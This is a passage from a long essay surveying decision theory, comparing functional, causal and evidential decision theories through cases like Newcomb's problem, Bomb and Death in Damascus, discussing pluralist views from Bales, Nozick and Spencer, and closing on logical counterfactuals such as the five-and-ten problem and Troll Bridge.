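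Real tournaments don't rely on imaginary replacements, but their results depend on which programs play each other. In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, random pairing gives cooperators an average of 1.5 and defectors 3. If the organiser pairs every program with another of its own kind, cooperators average 3 and defectors 1.

### Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from the cases in the FDT paper. When both boxes are transparent, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the agent sees in them. An agent that already has the blackmailer's letter loses far less by paying than by refusing. So CDT agents do better in each situation. FDT agents make up for this by ending up in better situations, and Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count that advantage if the agent's own dispositions produce it. The question is then which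 agent an engineer should build to get the highest lifetime score.

The engineer's answer depends on the agent's environment, since FDT would be a poor choice in a world where someone punishes its followers. The engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. If a causal agent in the game above values the other player's points as much as its own, it will try to maximize their combined points. Against a cooperator, the total is 6 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects; against a defector, the totals are 5 and 2. It cooperates either way. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it would almost never face that problem.

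Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT agents lead worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. The case favors CDT, however, because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows. If each father followed his son's theory, most sons who followed CDT would never have been born.

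In the comments on his critique, Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He preferred to compare the theories by their results over a wide range of problems, regardless of how those problems arose, but admitted he couldn't prove this test was better.

MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they mean by getting the most utility. Sometimes they mean the lifetime winnings of agents who follow a theory, sometimes the average over repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes how an agent would do in other possible worlds. He thinks they usually mean the first, and that it doesn't favour FDT. The theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that her best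 method would in any case be a set of quick rules of thumb, because no human brain can run CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment.

MacAskill's most vivid case is Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. FDT recommends taking Left. He thinks that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

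Demski replied by proposing an exact standard, under which the best theory is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. A policy of taking Left has no downside except in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor errs, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is therefore better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski also asked anyone who poses a problem to say how agents come to be in it, so that one can score them over everything that might have happened.

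MacAskill doubted this standard, giving the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her old probabilities, she should apparently choose avocado. Demski answered that the old probabilities apply to whole plans, and "take whichever I turn out to like" is a better plan than "take avocado". This reply avoids the absurd result, and Demski has a well-defined sense in which UDT is optimal for single-player games. But the standard still isn't neutral, because a person who has read the note and cares only about what will happen to her now has no evident reason to keep giving weight to cases she knows didn't occur.

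### Attempts to define a fair problem

MacAskill called it a weak argument to say that FDT wins in fair problems without being able to define "fair". Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged that fairness is hard to define. Suppose a game punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Intuitively, the CDT agent should be tested against a copy of itself instead, but they knew of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent one for another.

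The phrase "depends only on its behaviour" is also open to dispute. Schwarz points out that if it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

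*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to an attack on FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in the summer of 2026, gives a more detailed definition. Under this definition, the agent gets to make decisions, and predictors can simulate it perfectly. It knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations it might be in. Predictors respond to its actions and have no information about its decision theory.

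These rules deal with Newcomb's Revenge, a case in which the predictor pays $1,000,000 to an agent that would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent that knows the simulation might be used this way takes both boxes throughout and collects $1,001,000. It loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is in the ordinary problem, which would break the rule about knowledge.

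The defence of the rules is based on symmetry. If deception is allowed, FDT gets $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and CDT gets $1,001,000, but a mirror-image case gives each theory the other's score. Similarly, each predictor who rewards one theory by name is matched by another who rewards the other theory. If the cases in each pair have equal weight, they cancel out, leaving the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where FDT gets $1,000,000 and CDT gets $1,000.

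The equal weights are an assumption, since a problem and its mirror image may not be equally likely to come up. Some commenters also rejected the definition. One held that Newcomb's problem is unfair because it punishes agents for choosing the act that is more useful in the causal sense. The same commenter observed that each theory defines "expected utility" precisely in its own way, and so is best by its own definition. MacAskill likewise objected that scoring the classic cases requires first choosing a definition of expected utility, which is what the theories disagree about.

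FDT's supporters have a good answer to the charge that Newcomb's problem is rigged in FDT's favour. If the problem is reversed, so that the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take both boxes, CDT and FDT agents both take two boxes and get $1,001,000. CDT does no better than FDT in the reversed problem, so it doesn't make up for its loss in the original. Alphabetical decision theory can't adapt like this, so its successes are a matter of luck in a way that FDT's are not. But the comparison evaluates whole policies, including their effect on predictions, and causal theorists don't accept that acts should be evaluated this way.

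### Whether the theories are rivals

Comparing FDT with CDT and EDT may have been a mistake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributed much of the gap between LessWrong and academic decision theorists to a semantic disagreement about what the project is and what words like "right" mean. Bensinger replied that even if Christiano was right, showing that a dispute is merely verbal is a normal part of philosophers' work.

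The theories may also differ on what an agent is. In CDT, an agent is a particular physical system; in FDT, it is more like an algorithm, wherever it runs. A hypothetical "genetic decision theory" would count everyone with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who both followed it would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and do better than twins who both followed CDT, but nobody would conclude from this that a person is a genome. If good performance doesn't support the genetic view of agents, it is hard to see why it should support the algorithmic one.

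The comparison is a little unfair to FDT, because the genetic theory makes a checkable factual mistake. Twins often choose differently, and a genetic theorist whose twin defects gets nothing. Whether two systems' choices go together is a matter of fact, and people who follow a theory that gets it wrong will do worse. But a causal theorist can accept all the facts about which choices go together and still deny that they are reasons to act.

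A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested, more conciliatorily, that people don't know how to formalise problems that contain very good predictors, but that their decision theories aren't wrong. On this view, game theorists would get the right answer by their usual methods once someone specified such a problem properly.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, makes a similar argument. A predictor who acts on what an agent would have done is in effect another player, so Bomb resembles ransomware. An extortionist attacks companies that she expects to pay, and she loses something by attacking one that refuses. A company with a firm policy of refusing is almost always safe, but it suffers a heavy loss on the rare occasion when she misjudges it. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", the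 author writes, and doubts that the word "rational" settles which is correct. Game theorists have argued for decades about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the person who made it.

### How far the argument reaches

The comparison with models of computation supports anti-realism less than it seems to. One reader of the original post pointed out that computer scientists have a field devoted to ranking such models by what they can compute. Some models are strictly more powerful than others, and some are equivalent. The reader expected decision theories to form a similar partial order, in which some are better than others for anyone able to use them. Another reader asked what "better" could mean there, if not success by some chosen standard. That is a fair question, but if one theory lost to another by every reasonable standard, it would be worse regardless of which of those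 standards anyone chose.

CDT comes close to this in one case. Death, who perfectly predicts where an agent will be and goes there, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and it values survival at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so whichever city it expects to choose, the other looks safer. In one well-developed version of CDT, the agent ends up choosing at random, staying with probability 50.05%, but Death can still foresee its choice. Someone then offers it, for $1, a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escape. The agent calculates that it already has about that chance, so it declines the coin and is certain to die.

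This is better evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, and defends CDT by arguing that one-boxers' riches don't count against it. (He then constructs another problem in which, he claims, an argument from riches does succeed against EDT.) But in Damascus nobody is given better opportunities than anyone else. Exactly one city is safe, everyone can buy the coin, and only those who buy it ever survive. Schwarz denies that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong in any case he knows of.

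A causal theorist can still appeal to the first of the eight readings, on which the agent would live if a miracle sent it to the other city after Death had made his prediction. But no agent gets that reward, so counting it is rather like giving Floating Decision Theory credit for the soft landing. The anti-realist's own joke is therefore a reason to doubt that all eight readings are equally good measures of performance, at least when the predictor is perfect.

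Dropping the first reading still leaves more than one winner. The second favours EDT in the smoking lesion and the fourth favours FDT, and both concern scores that agents could really get. If an engineer knows what an agent is for, which problems it will face and how its copies will meet, the question of which algorithm will do best has an answer, so the argument doesn't defeat performance standards in general. It does work against the further step from "best for this purpose" to "correct", which requires a reason to privilege one comparison over the others. That reason can't be that its winner scores higher, because each comparison has its own winner.

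## Whether several decision theories could be correct at once

Nobody has to favor one comparison if more than one decision theory can be correct. There might be facts about what it is rational to choose even if no theory is uniquely correct. The commenters on Ngo's essay mostly ignored this possibility, but academic philosophers have developed it under the name "pluralism". The name covers quite different views, some of which still imply that every problem has one right answer.

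### Bales and indeterminacy

Bales (2018) argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* that CDT and EDT are both part of the true account of rational choice. He holds that the notion of a rationally permissible act is indeterminate, and that each theory is one way of making it precise, or one "sharpening" of it.

The word "bigger" works similarly when applied to cities. It can mean having more people or covering more land. A city that has more of both is definitely bigger, but if one city has more people and the other has more land, there is no further fact about which is bigger. Likewise, an act is definitely permissible if both CDT and EDT permit it, and definitely impermissible if both forbid it. In Newcomb's problem, CDT permits only two-boxing and EDT permits only one-boxing, so neither act is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible. Bales can therefore accept normative facts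 in the many everyday cases where the theories agree.

The obvious objection is that an agent in front of the boxes still has to choose, even when two correct theories conflict. A pluralist can answer that either choice will do, because nobody can criticise one of them without taking sides between the sharpenings. That answer is tolerable when the stakes are balanced, but it sounds wrong if the transparent box holds a single dollar. One-boxing then loses a dollar according to CDT, while two-boxing loses an expected $979,999 according to EDT. The pluralist could take account of how much is at stake according to each theory, but would then need a way to add the two amounts together.

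### Nozick's weights

Nozick proposed such a way in 1993, when he returned to Newcomb's problem, which he had published in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, quote his view that it would be unreasonable to be absolutely confident in any one principle of decision. Few people would take both boxes for just one extra dollar, as absolute confidence in the causal argument requires, or leave behind a transparent box holding close to a million, as absolute confidence in the evidential argument requires.

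Nozick lets both theories count. The agent works out the value of each option according to EDT and according to CDT, multiplies each figure by that theory's weight, and adds the results. Let *w* be the weight of EDT, 1 − *w* the weight of CDT, and *K* the number of dollars in the transparent box. With a million at stake and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT favours one-boxing by 980,000 − *K*, and CDT favours two-boxing by *K*. The agent should take one box if

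w × (980,000 − K) > (1 − w) × K

which simplifies to K < w × 980,000. With equal weights, the agent takes one box until the transparent box holds $490,000. If EDT has a weight of only 10%, the agent switches at $98,000. With the usual $1,000, any weight above about 0.1% is enough for one-boxing.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) points out that Nozick's weights measure how much normative force each theory has, not how likely it is to be true. This makes him a pluralist, though his view still gives a definite verdict in nearly every case. Once someone sets the weights, the weighted sum is itself a single decision theory. But it is hard to see what could make one set of weights correct, such as one that gives EDT 10% rather than 20%.

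### Uncertainty between theories

The same arithmetic can express the non-pluralist view that exactly one theory is correct and the agent doesn't know which. The weight *w* is then the agent's degree of confidence that EDT is correct.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, used this idea to explain why people side with CDT in the smoking lesion problem but against it in the Psychopath Button. In the Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. The agent would welcome that result but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. MacAskill thought that accounting for uncertainty gave strong new reasons to prefer the causal approach.

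*The Evidentialist's Wager* uses two versions of Newcomb's problem to argue for hedging between theories. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000. EDT ranks the two acts exactly equally, but on CDT leaving the transparent box wastes $980,000, so even someone who is 90% sure of EDT should take both boxes. In the second, the transparent box is empty. CDT ranks the acts equally and EDT strongly favours taking one box, so someone who is 90% sure of CDT should take only one. An agent that simply followed the correct theory would have no reason to favour either act in the first case if that theory is EDT, or in the second if it is CDT.

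MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. With lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it. An agent who is uncertain which theory is correct should buy the book to find out. If Bales is right, though, readers would learn from it that there is nothing to find out about Newcomb's problem beyond what each theory recommends, while on Nozick's view it would contain a table of weights.

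### The wager for EDT

In the case that leads to the wager, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected one-boxing and none otherwise. If we assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong, EDT favours one-boxing by nine lives, and CDT favours two-boxing by one. An agent that is 99% sure of CDT and gives EDT the other 1% weights these differences by its confidence in each theory. One-boxing gets 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the agent takes both boxes.

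Suppose that the universe contains other agents who face the same problem and always choose as this one does. Under CDT nothing changes, because the agent has no effect on them. Under EDT, one-boxing is also good news about all the others. With twelve such agents in total, the stake under EDT rises to 108 lives. One-boxing now gets 0.01 × 108 = 1.08, which is more than 0.99. The universe is probably very large, so MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT. They note that the argument works equally well for FDT, which is also sensitive to these correlations.

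The agent has to care about strangers, and its choices have to be correlated mostly with those of agents whose success it welcomes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone choosing for charity who has an evil twin. The twin faces the same problem with half the money and donates his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Because the twin makes the matching choice, the amount at stake under EDT falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while the amount at stake under CDT stays at $10,000.

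The wager also requires a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a common scale is easier to establish here than in ethics, where rival theories differ on what is valuable. CDT and EDT differ only in the probabilities they use, so a life saved can count the same under both.

A harder objection to meet is that someone unsure between CDT and EDT should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, then unsure how to handle the second uncertainty, and so on without end. One rival rule, for example, is to ignore the stakes and follow the theory one finds most likely. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. The numbers should also make a reader uneasy. At one-in-a-million confidence in EDT, about 111,000 matching agents would still be enough for the wager to favor EDT, so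 in a large enough universe the evidence for CDT hardly matters. Even if the wager succeeds, it recommends an act to someone who is uncertain and does not show that EDT is true.

### Spencer's pluralism

Another kind of pluralist thinks that different decision theories apply to different problems. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, assumes that an option is rational because it maximises some quantity. Monists think this is always the same quantity, such as CDT's or EDT's expected value, but Spencer thinks it varies from one problem to another.

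He rejects EDT because he is convinced an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He rejects CDT because of cases like the Frustrater, in which an agent must choose one of three options: an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in box B if she expected the agent to take box A, and in box A if she expected it to take box B. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Whatever the agent believes, the expected contents of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never permits taking the envelope, even though an agent that takes a box will almost certainly find it empty.

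Another case rules out most of the alternatives. One of two boxes, white or black, holds $100, and the agent gets whichever it points to, plus $5 if it points with its right hand. The predictor again tries to put the money in the other box. She is right 90% of the time about right-handed pointing but only 50% of the time about left-handed pointing. Pointing with the right hand gets 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15 on average, and with the left hand $50. Spencer thinks the agent should use its left hand, although pointing to the same box with the right hand would pay $5 more wherever the money is. He then argues:

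1. If one option pays more than every other option, however the facts outside the agent's control turn out, the agent must choose it.
2. As the two-handed case shows, an agent may sometimes choose an option even though one of the others would pay more however those facts turn out.
3. If the agent can't point to the black box, only two options remain, and by the first premise it must point to the white box with its right hand. Removing some options has reversed the ranking of the two that are left.
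4. CDT's and EDT's expected values can't behave like this. They rank two options in the same order whatever else is available, just as the taller of two people stays taller when others leave the room.
5. So no quantity of this sort makes options rational in every case.

A causal decision theorist will reject the second premise, and an evidential decision theorist will reject the first. A monist who accepts both can still look for a quantity that depends on the alternatives. Spencer admits that such a quantity must exist, since anyone could define one that is 1 for every permissible option and 0 for the rest. But he objects that a quantity like this explains nothing. If all that ultimately matters is getting valuable outcomes, a monist needs to explain why maximising this particular quantity should matter.

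Spencer himself holds that an agent should use the best quantity that can guide it. A quantity can guide an agent only if some option scores highest on it and still does when the agent supposes that it will choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's expected value meets this condition, because two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever the agent expects to do. It fails the condition in the Frustrater, where settling on box A makes box B look better.

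When CDT fails in this way, Spencer moves gradually towards EDT. CDT holds fixed all the history that the agent can't affect. The agent now stops holding the most recent stretch fixed, treats its choice as evidence about what happened then, and checks again for a stable option. If there is none, it does the same with a longer stretch, until it finds a stable option or holds nothing fixed, which is EDT. In the Frustrater, the agent stops once the prediction is no longer held fixed. It then expects almost nothing from either box, so it takes the $40.

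Spencer's rule doesn't always agree with EDT. In a more complicated version of the two-handed case, one of two minions makes the prediction. One minion is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, whichever hand the agent uses. Two days ago a further predictor assigned the 90% minion to agents she expected to use their right hands and the 50% minion to the others. EDT still recommends the left hand, which has an expected payoff of $50, against $15 for the right. Spencer's rule sets aside only yesterday's prediction and holds the minion's identity fixed, so it recommends the right hand, whose expected payoff is $5 higher against either minion. Awkwardly, the rule recommends the left hand if the minions make their predictions before either is assigned to the agent. Spencer isn't sure whether that is wrong, and he suggests that ordering the facts differently might avoid it.

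Two correct theories never conflict on Spencer's view, because exactly one quantity counts in each problem. Spencer accepts that there is always a fact about which options are permissible. R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that an adequate decision theory must satisfy two principles, and proved that no theory can satisfy both. Spencer rejects both principles. So a realist who believes in one correct decision theory could adopt Spencer's rule as that theory. The rule is pluralist about why choices are rational, but it allows only one correct answer about which choices are rational.

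The rule also depends on what makes one quantity "best". Spencer scores each quantity by the value an agent expects from following it, with expectations calculated as in CDT. In a simulation of 15,000 random decisions, CDT scored 1, EDT scored 0.9642, and three intermediate quantities fell between them in the expected order. But this measure guarantees that CDT comes first, and an evidential theorist would use another. Spencer answers that he has found no plausible measure that favours EDT without sometimes ranking it above a rule that always picks the option that is in fact best.

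Spencer's simplest case for pluralism involves no predictors. A firefighter calculates the expected number of rescues for each of three doors, writes the results on a card and then loses it. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. She has no time to recalculate. She should go through the middle door, although she is certain it doesn't have the highest expected value. A monist can say that she is maximising her expectation of the expected value, but Spencer can then describe someone who has lost track of that figure too.

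### More than one causal decision theory

Pluralists about CDT and EDT treat each as a definite theory, but Schwarz, who defends CDT, worries about how exactly to formulate it. In *Why would you do that?* (2019), he asks what an agent should imagine when it considers an act it has every reason not to do.

Schwarz gives the example of someone who is afraid of heights and stays away from a cliff edge. If she imagines a world where she goes to the edge because her motives are different, she isn't afraid there and enjoys the view, so the theory wrongly tells her to go. If she keeps her actual motives fixed, she imagines walking to the edge because of some glitch in her brain, then turning round in confusion and seeing a doctor, which isn't what she wants to evaluate either. Schwarz thinks mixing the two approaches only combines their problems. A commenter suggested stipulating that she goes for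 some reason that keeps motivating her, but Schwarz asked what she would be thinking if she had no reason at all to go.

There is a similar choice about physics. If the laws of nature and the past together determine everything, an agent could have acted differently only if the laws or the past had been different. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed that turns on this. The bet is about whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that the agent would not raise its arm:

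| | It was inevitable | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

An agent that is certain of determinism knows that it will lose $1 if it raises its arm and win $1 if it doesn't. But the usual version of CDT keeps the past fixed and allows a small violation of the laws of nature. It gives "inevitable" the same probability *p* for both acts, so raising the arm is worth 11*p* − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11*p* − 10. The agent therefore raises its arm and loses $1. Another version keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, which gives the right answer here. Kment shows that this version goes wrong in a matching bet about what the laws are, so CDT, like FDT, evidently still has unresolved problems with the meaning of "if".

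Kment's remedy is to evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything the decision doesn't affect. An agent should therefore use EDT on the supposition that those unaffected facts determine what it does, use CDT on the supposition that they don't, and take a weighted average of the results. This resembles Nozick's formula, but the weights depend on the agent's beliefs about whether its act is determined, so there is no puzzle about what could set them. The theory agrees with ordinary CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem and disagrees in others. Kment doesn't claim that it handles the other kinds of counterexample to CDT, including several of Spencer's.

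### Disagreement about Newcomb's problem

More than fifty years after Nozick's paper, people who know the arguments well still disagree. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post, reports that 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two in the site's 2012 survey, so one-boxers were about 90% of those who picked an answer. Academic philosophers lean the other way. MacAskill and colleagues say that CDT has more adherents, citing David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2014 report on the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, and they assume that most decision theorists would take both boxes even when lives are at stake.

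Some of this disagreement may not be about decision theory. In a study that MacAskill and colleagues helped to run, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that weighs the theories as described above will take one box even if it is 99% sure of CDT. One-boxing is therefore poor evidence that somebody accepts EDT or FDT. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that many one-boxers don't accept the stipulation that their choice can't affect the contents of the box.

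Those explanations don't cover the specialists, who understand the set-up and argue about the theories directly. Their disagreement is a good reason to be less than certain of CDT, which is how the wager uses it. It is a weaker reason to think there is no unique answer, since experts were confidently wrong about the matrix multiplication exponent even though it had a definite value. But OpenAI's proof of November 2026 showed that the exponent is 9/4, while decision theorists have no agreed method for settling their question.

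If Bales is right, we should expect a lasting split, since each side is relying on a legitimate way of making the same notion precise. Someone who believes in a unique answer has to say that one side is mistaken, and so far nobody has identified a mistake that the side in question acknowledges. That is some evidence for indeterminacy, but philosophers also disagree about pluralism, so by the same reasoning there might be no fact about whether Bales is right.

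## What each view implies for solving logical counterfactuals

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should compare what would follow from each possible output of its own program. Nobody has a general method for this, and the obvious methods fail even when the choice involves no predictors or copies and everyone agrees on the answer.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of the game. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, its program works like this:

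1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*".
2. If the search finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks safe, because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. It finds a proof of the following statement, S:

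S: If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

In formal logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. The second half of S is therefore true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The proof, which *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out in symbols, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Then the agent finds the proof, sees that $5 is more than nothing, and takes the $5.
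3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. But the agent needed to know what it would get by taking the $10, and it relied on an "if" statement that is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

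The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds that either bill is better. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* concludes that in a game this simple, the agent will probably find the legitimate proof first. This isn't guaranteed, though, and the agent is more likely to find a spurious proof first as its world gets more complicated.

A better-known fix makes the agent do whatever it proves it won't do. If it finds a proof that it won't take the $10, it immediately takes the $10. That would make the proof's conclusion false, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof, which blocks the spurious argument. By December 2018, *What are some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals* treated the five-and-ten problem as solved by this trick and asked what problems remained. The answers included coordination games, bargaining, and a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

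The patch also protects only an agent that is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably achieves one. Suppose someone uses it to evaluate a program that always outputs "Low", when the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Med", so the statement "if it outputs Med, the result is worth 3" is trivially true, and the procedure may return Med as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. A general theory would have to explain what it means for a program like this to have chosen High.

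### Three expectations about a solution

A realist expects there to be one correct account of logical counterfactuals, fixed by the structure of computation, that researchers could discover. Soares and Fallenstein were looking for something like this, a procedure that would take a description of any environment and an agent in it and identify the best action available to that agent. But they were not confident of finding it. If a fixed program outputs something other than what it outputs, some law of logic must fail, and they weren't sure it was meaningful to ask which one.

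Realists can take encouragement from the history of computing. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a mechanical procedure can compute, then proved that the definitions all covered exactly the same functions. Definitions of logical counterfactuals have not so far agreed in this way, but if independent ones did, that would be strong evidence that there is a correct account to find.

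A sceptic expects several conventions for counterfactuals, each suited to some purpose. Chris Leong, who has written a long series of posts on the subject, argues that the universe contains no counterfactuals and that people construct them. On this view, looking for the true definition of a counterfactual is a mistake, though some definitions are more natural or useful than others. Leong thought that the five-and-ten problem arose only because researchers had used the "if" of logic to represent the "if" of choice, and that almost any other design would avoid it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, pointed out that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) can get stuck too, because if it is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined. Leong accepted that the problem was broader than it had seemed.

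On a third view, counterfactuals belong to the agent's own model of the world, and only coherence constrains them. Probability is the usual comparison. Two forecasters can give different chances of rain without either being irrational, but a forecaster who gives 70% to rain and 70% to no rain has made a mistake. Similarly, two agents could disagree about what would have happened, as long as each follows certain rules. One of the most basic is that if you suppose the action you actually took, you should get the outcome that actually happened.

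Demski leans towards the third view. He denies that there is a true decision theory "out there", and has said that people "invented, not discovered" what they wanted from counterfactuals, utility and probability. But he still thinks the confusion about counterfactuals is real. It is reasonable to believe both, because an agent that takes the $5 ends up with less money whichever philosophy of counterfactuals is right.

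In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's estimate of what an act would bring about should match its estimate conditional on the act, as in EDT, because otherwise someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose. But an agent that derives the first estimate from the second fails at Troll Bridge. There, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, by an argument like the one in the five-and-ten problem, so it never crosses, whatever it believed at first. Demski's remedy is to keep the two estimates separate, so that they agree in every situation the agent really meets but can differ inside a hypothetical one. The agent could then still expect 10 from crossing while supposing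 that it had proved crossing leads to −10, which blocks the proof. Demski thought this approach had a high chance of basically solving the problem, but he had not yet constructed such a theory.

### A program similar to one's own

All three views agree that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the $10, so we can't use that problem to decide between them. They disagree about a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a program similar but not identical to its own, where the question is whether the other program's output would be different if the agent's were.

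One reply in *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* is that a prisoner's dilemma doesn't raise the problem, since two agents can choose differently without logical contradiction. This is true of programs in general, but an agent that compares its options still has to suppose something impossible about at least one deterministic program.

Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time. With the payoffs from their earlier example (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), cooperating averages 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But this case is easy only because the description specifies how the opponent's move depends on the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to handle a program that tends to make the same choices as the agent but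 doesn't refer to the agent. Even an exact copy could be hard to recognise if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it.

To see what is missing, suppose that programs P and Q share a routine that rates the prospects for cooperation in whole numbers from 0 to 10. P cooperates if the rating is at least 6, and Q if it is at least 5. The rating is 7, so both cooperate and get 2. What would P have got by defecting? It depends on what we imagine was different:

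| What we imagine was different | What Q does | What P gets by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| P's cut-off was 8 | Cooperates | 3 |
| The rating was 5, the smallest change that makes P defect | Cooperates | 3 |
| The rating was anything from 0 to 5, all equally likely | Defects unless the rating was 5 | About 1.33 on average |

P does better by defecting in the first two rows and by cooperating in the third. The smallest-change rule advises P to defect and Q to cooperate, although their programs differ in only one number. Any rating low enough to make Q defect also makes P defect, so Q would get only 1 by defecting.

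For a realist, one way of imagining the difference is correct, even if it isn't in the table. FDT as it stands doesn't identify which one. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares explain that two choices depend on each other when the systems making them implement the same mathematical function. But P and Q implement different functions, because they make different moves when the rating is 5. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

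Such a theory must say whether the link between P and Q lies in their shared routine or in their behaviour. Suppose engineers rewrite Q to make exactly the same moves without using the routine. If the link lies in the routine, this change destroys it, even though Q behaves as before. If the link lies in behaviour alone, the realist needs a measure of how alike two functions are, and there are many such measures. Bensinger's remark that FDT is about which choices an agent should produce, and not the steps by which it reaches them, suggests that the link should lie in behaviour, but it gives no way to choose a measure.

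The sceptic thinks each row of the table is the answer to somebody's question. A technician who can change only P's cut-off should use the first row, and the designer of the shared routine should use the third. Once we know who is asking and what they can change, the sceptic thinks there is nothing left to discover.

This works well for people outside the game, but P has to move without being able to change its cut-off or the routine. The sceptic can reply that P's designers should choose a convention in advance, based on the opponents P is likely to meet. That is good practical advice, but if Q's designers are a similar team reasoning in a similar way, P's designers face the same question: if they chose differently, would Q's designers do so too?

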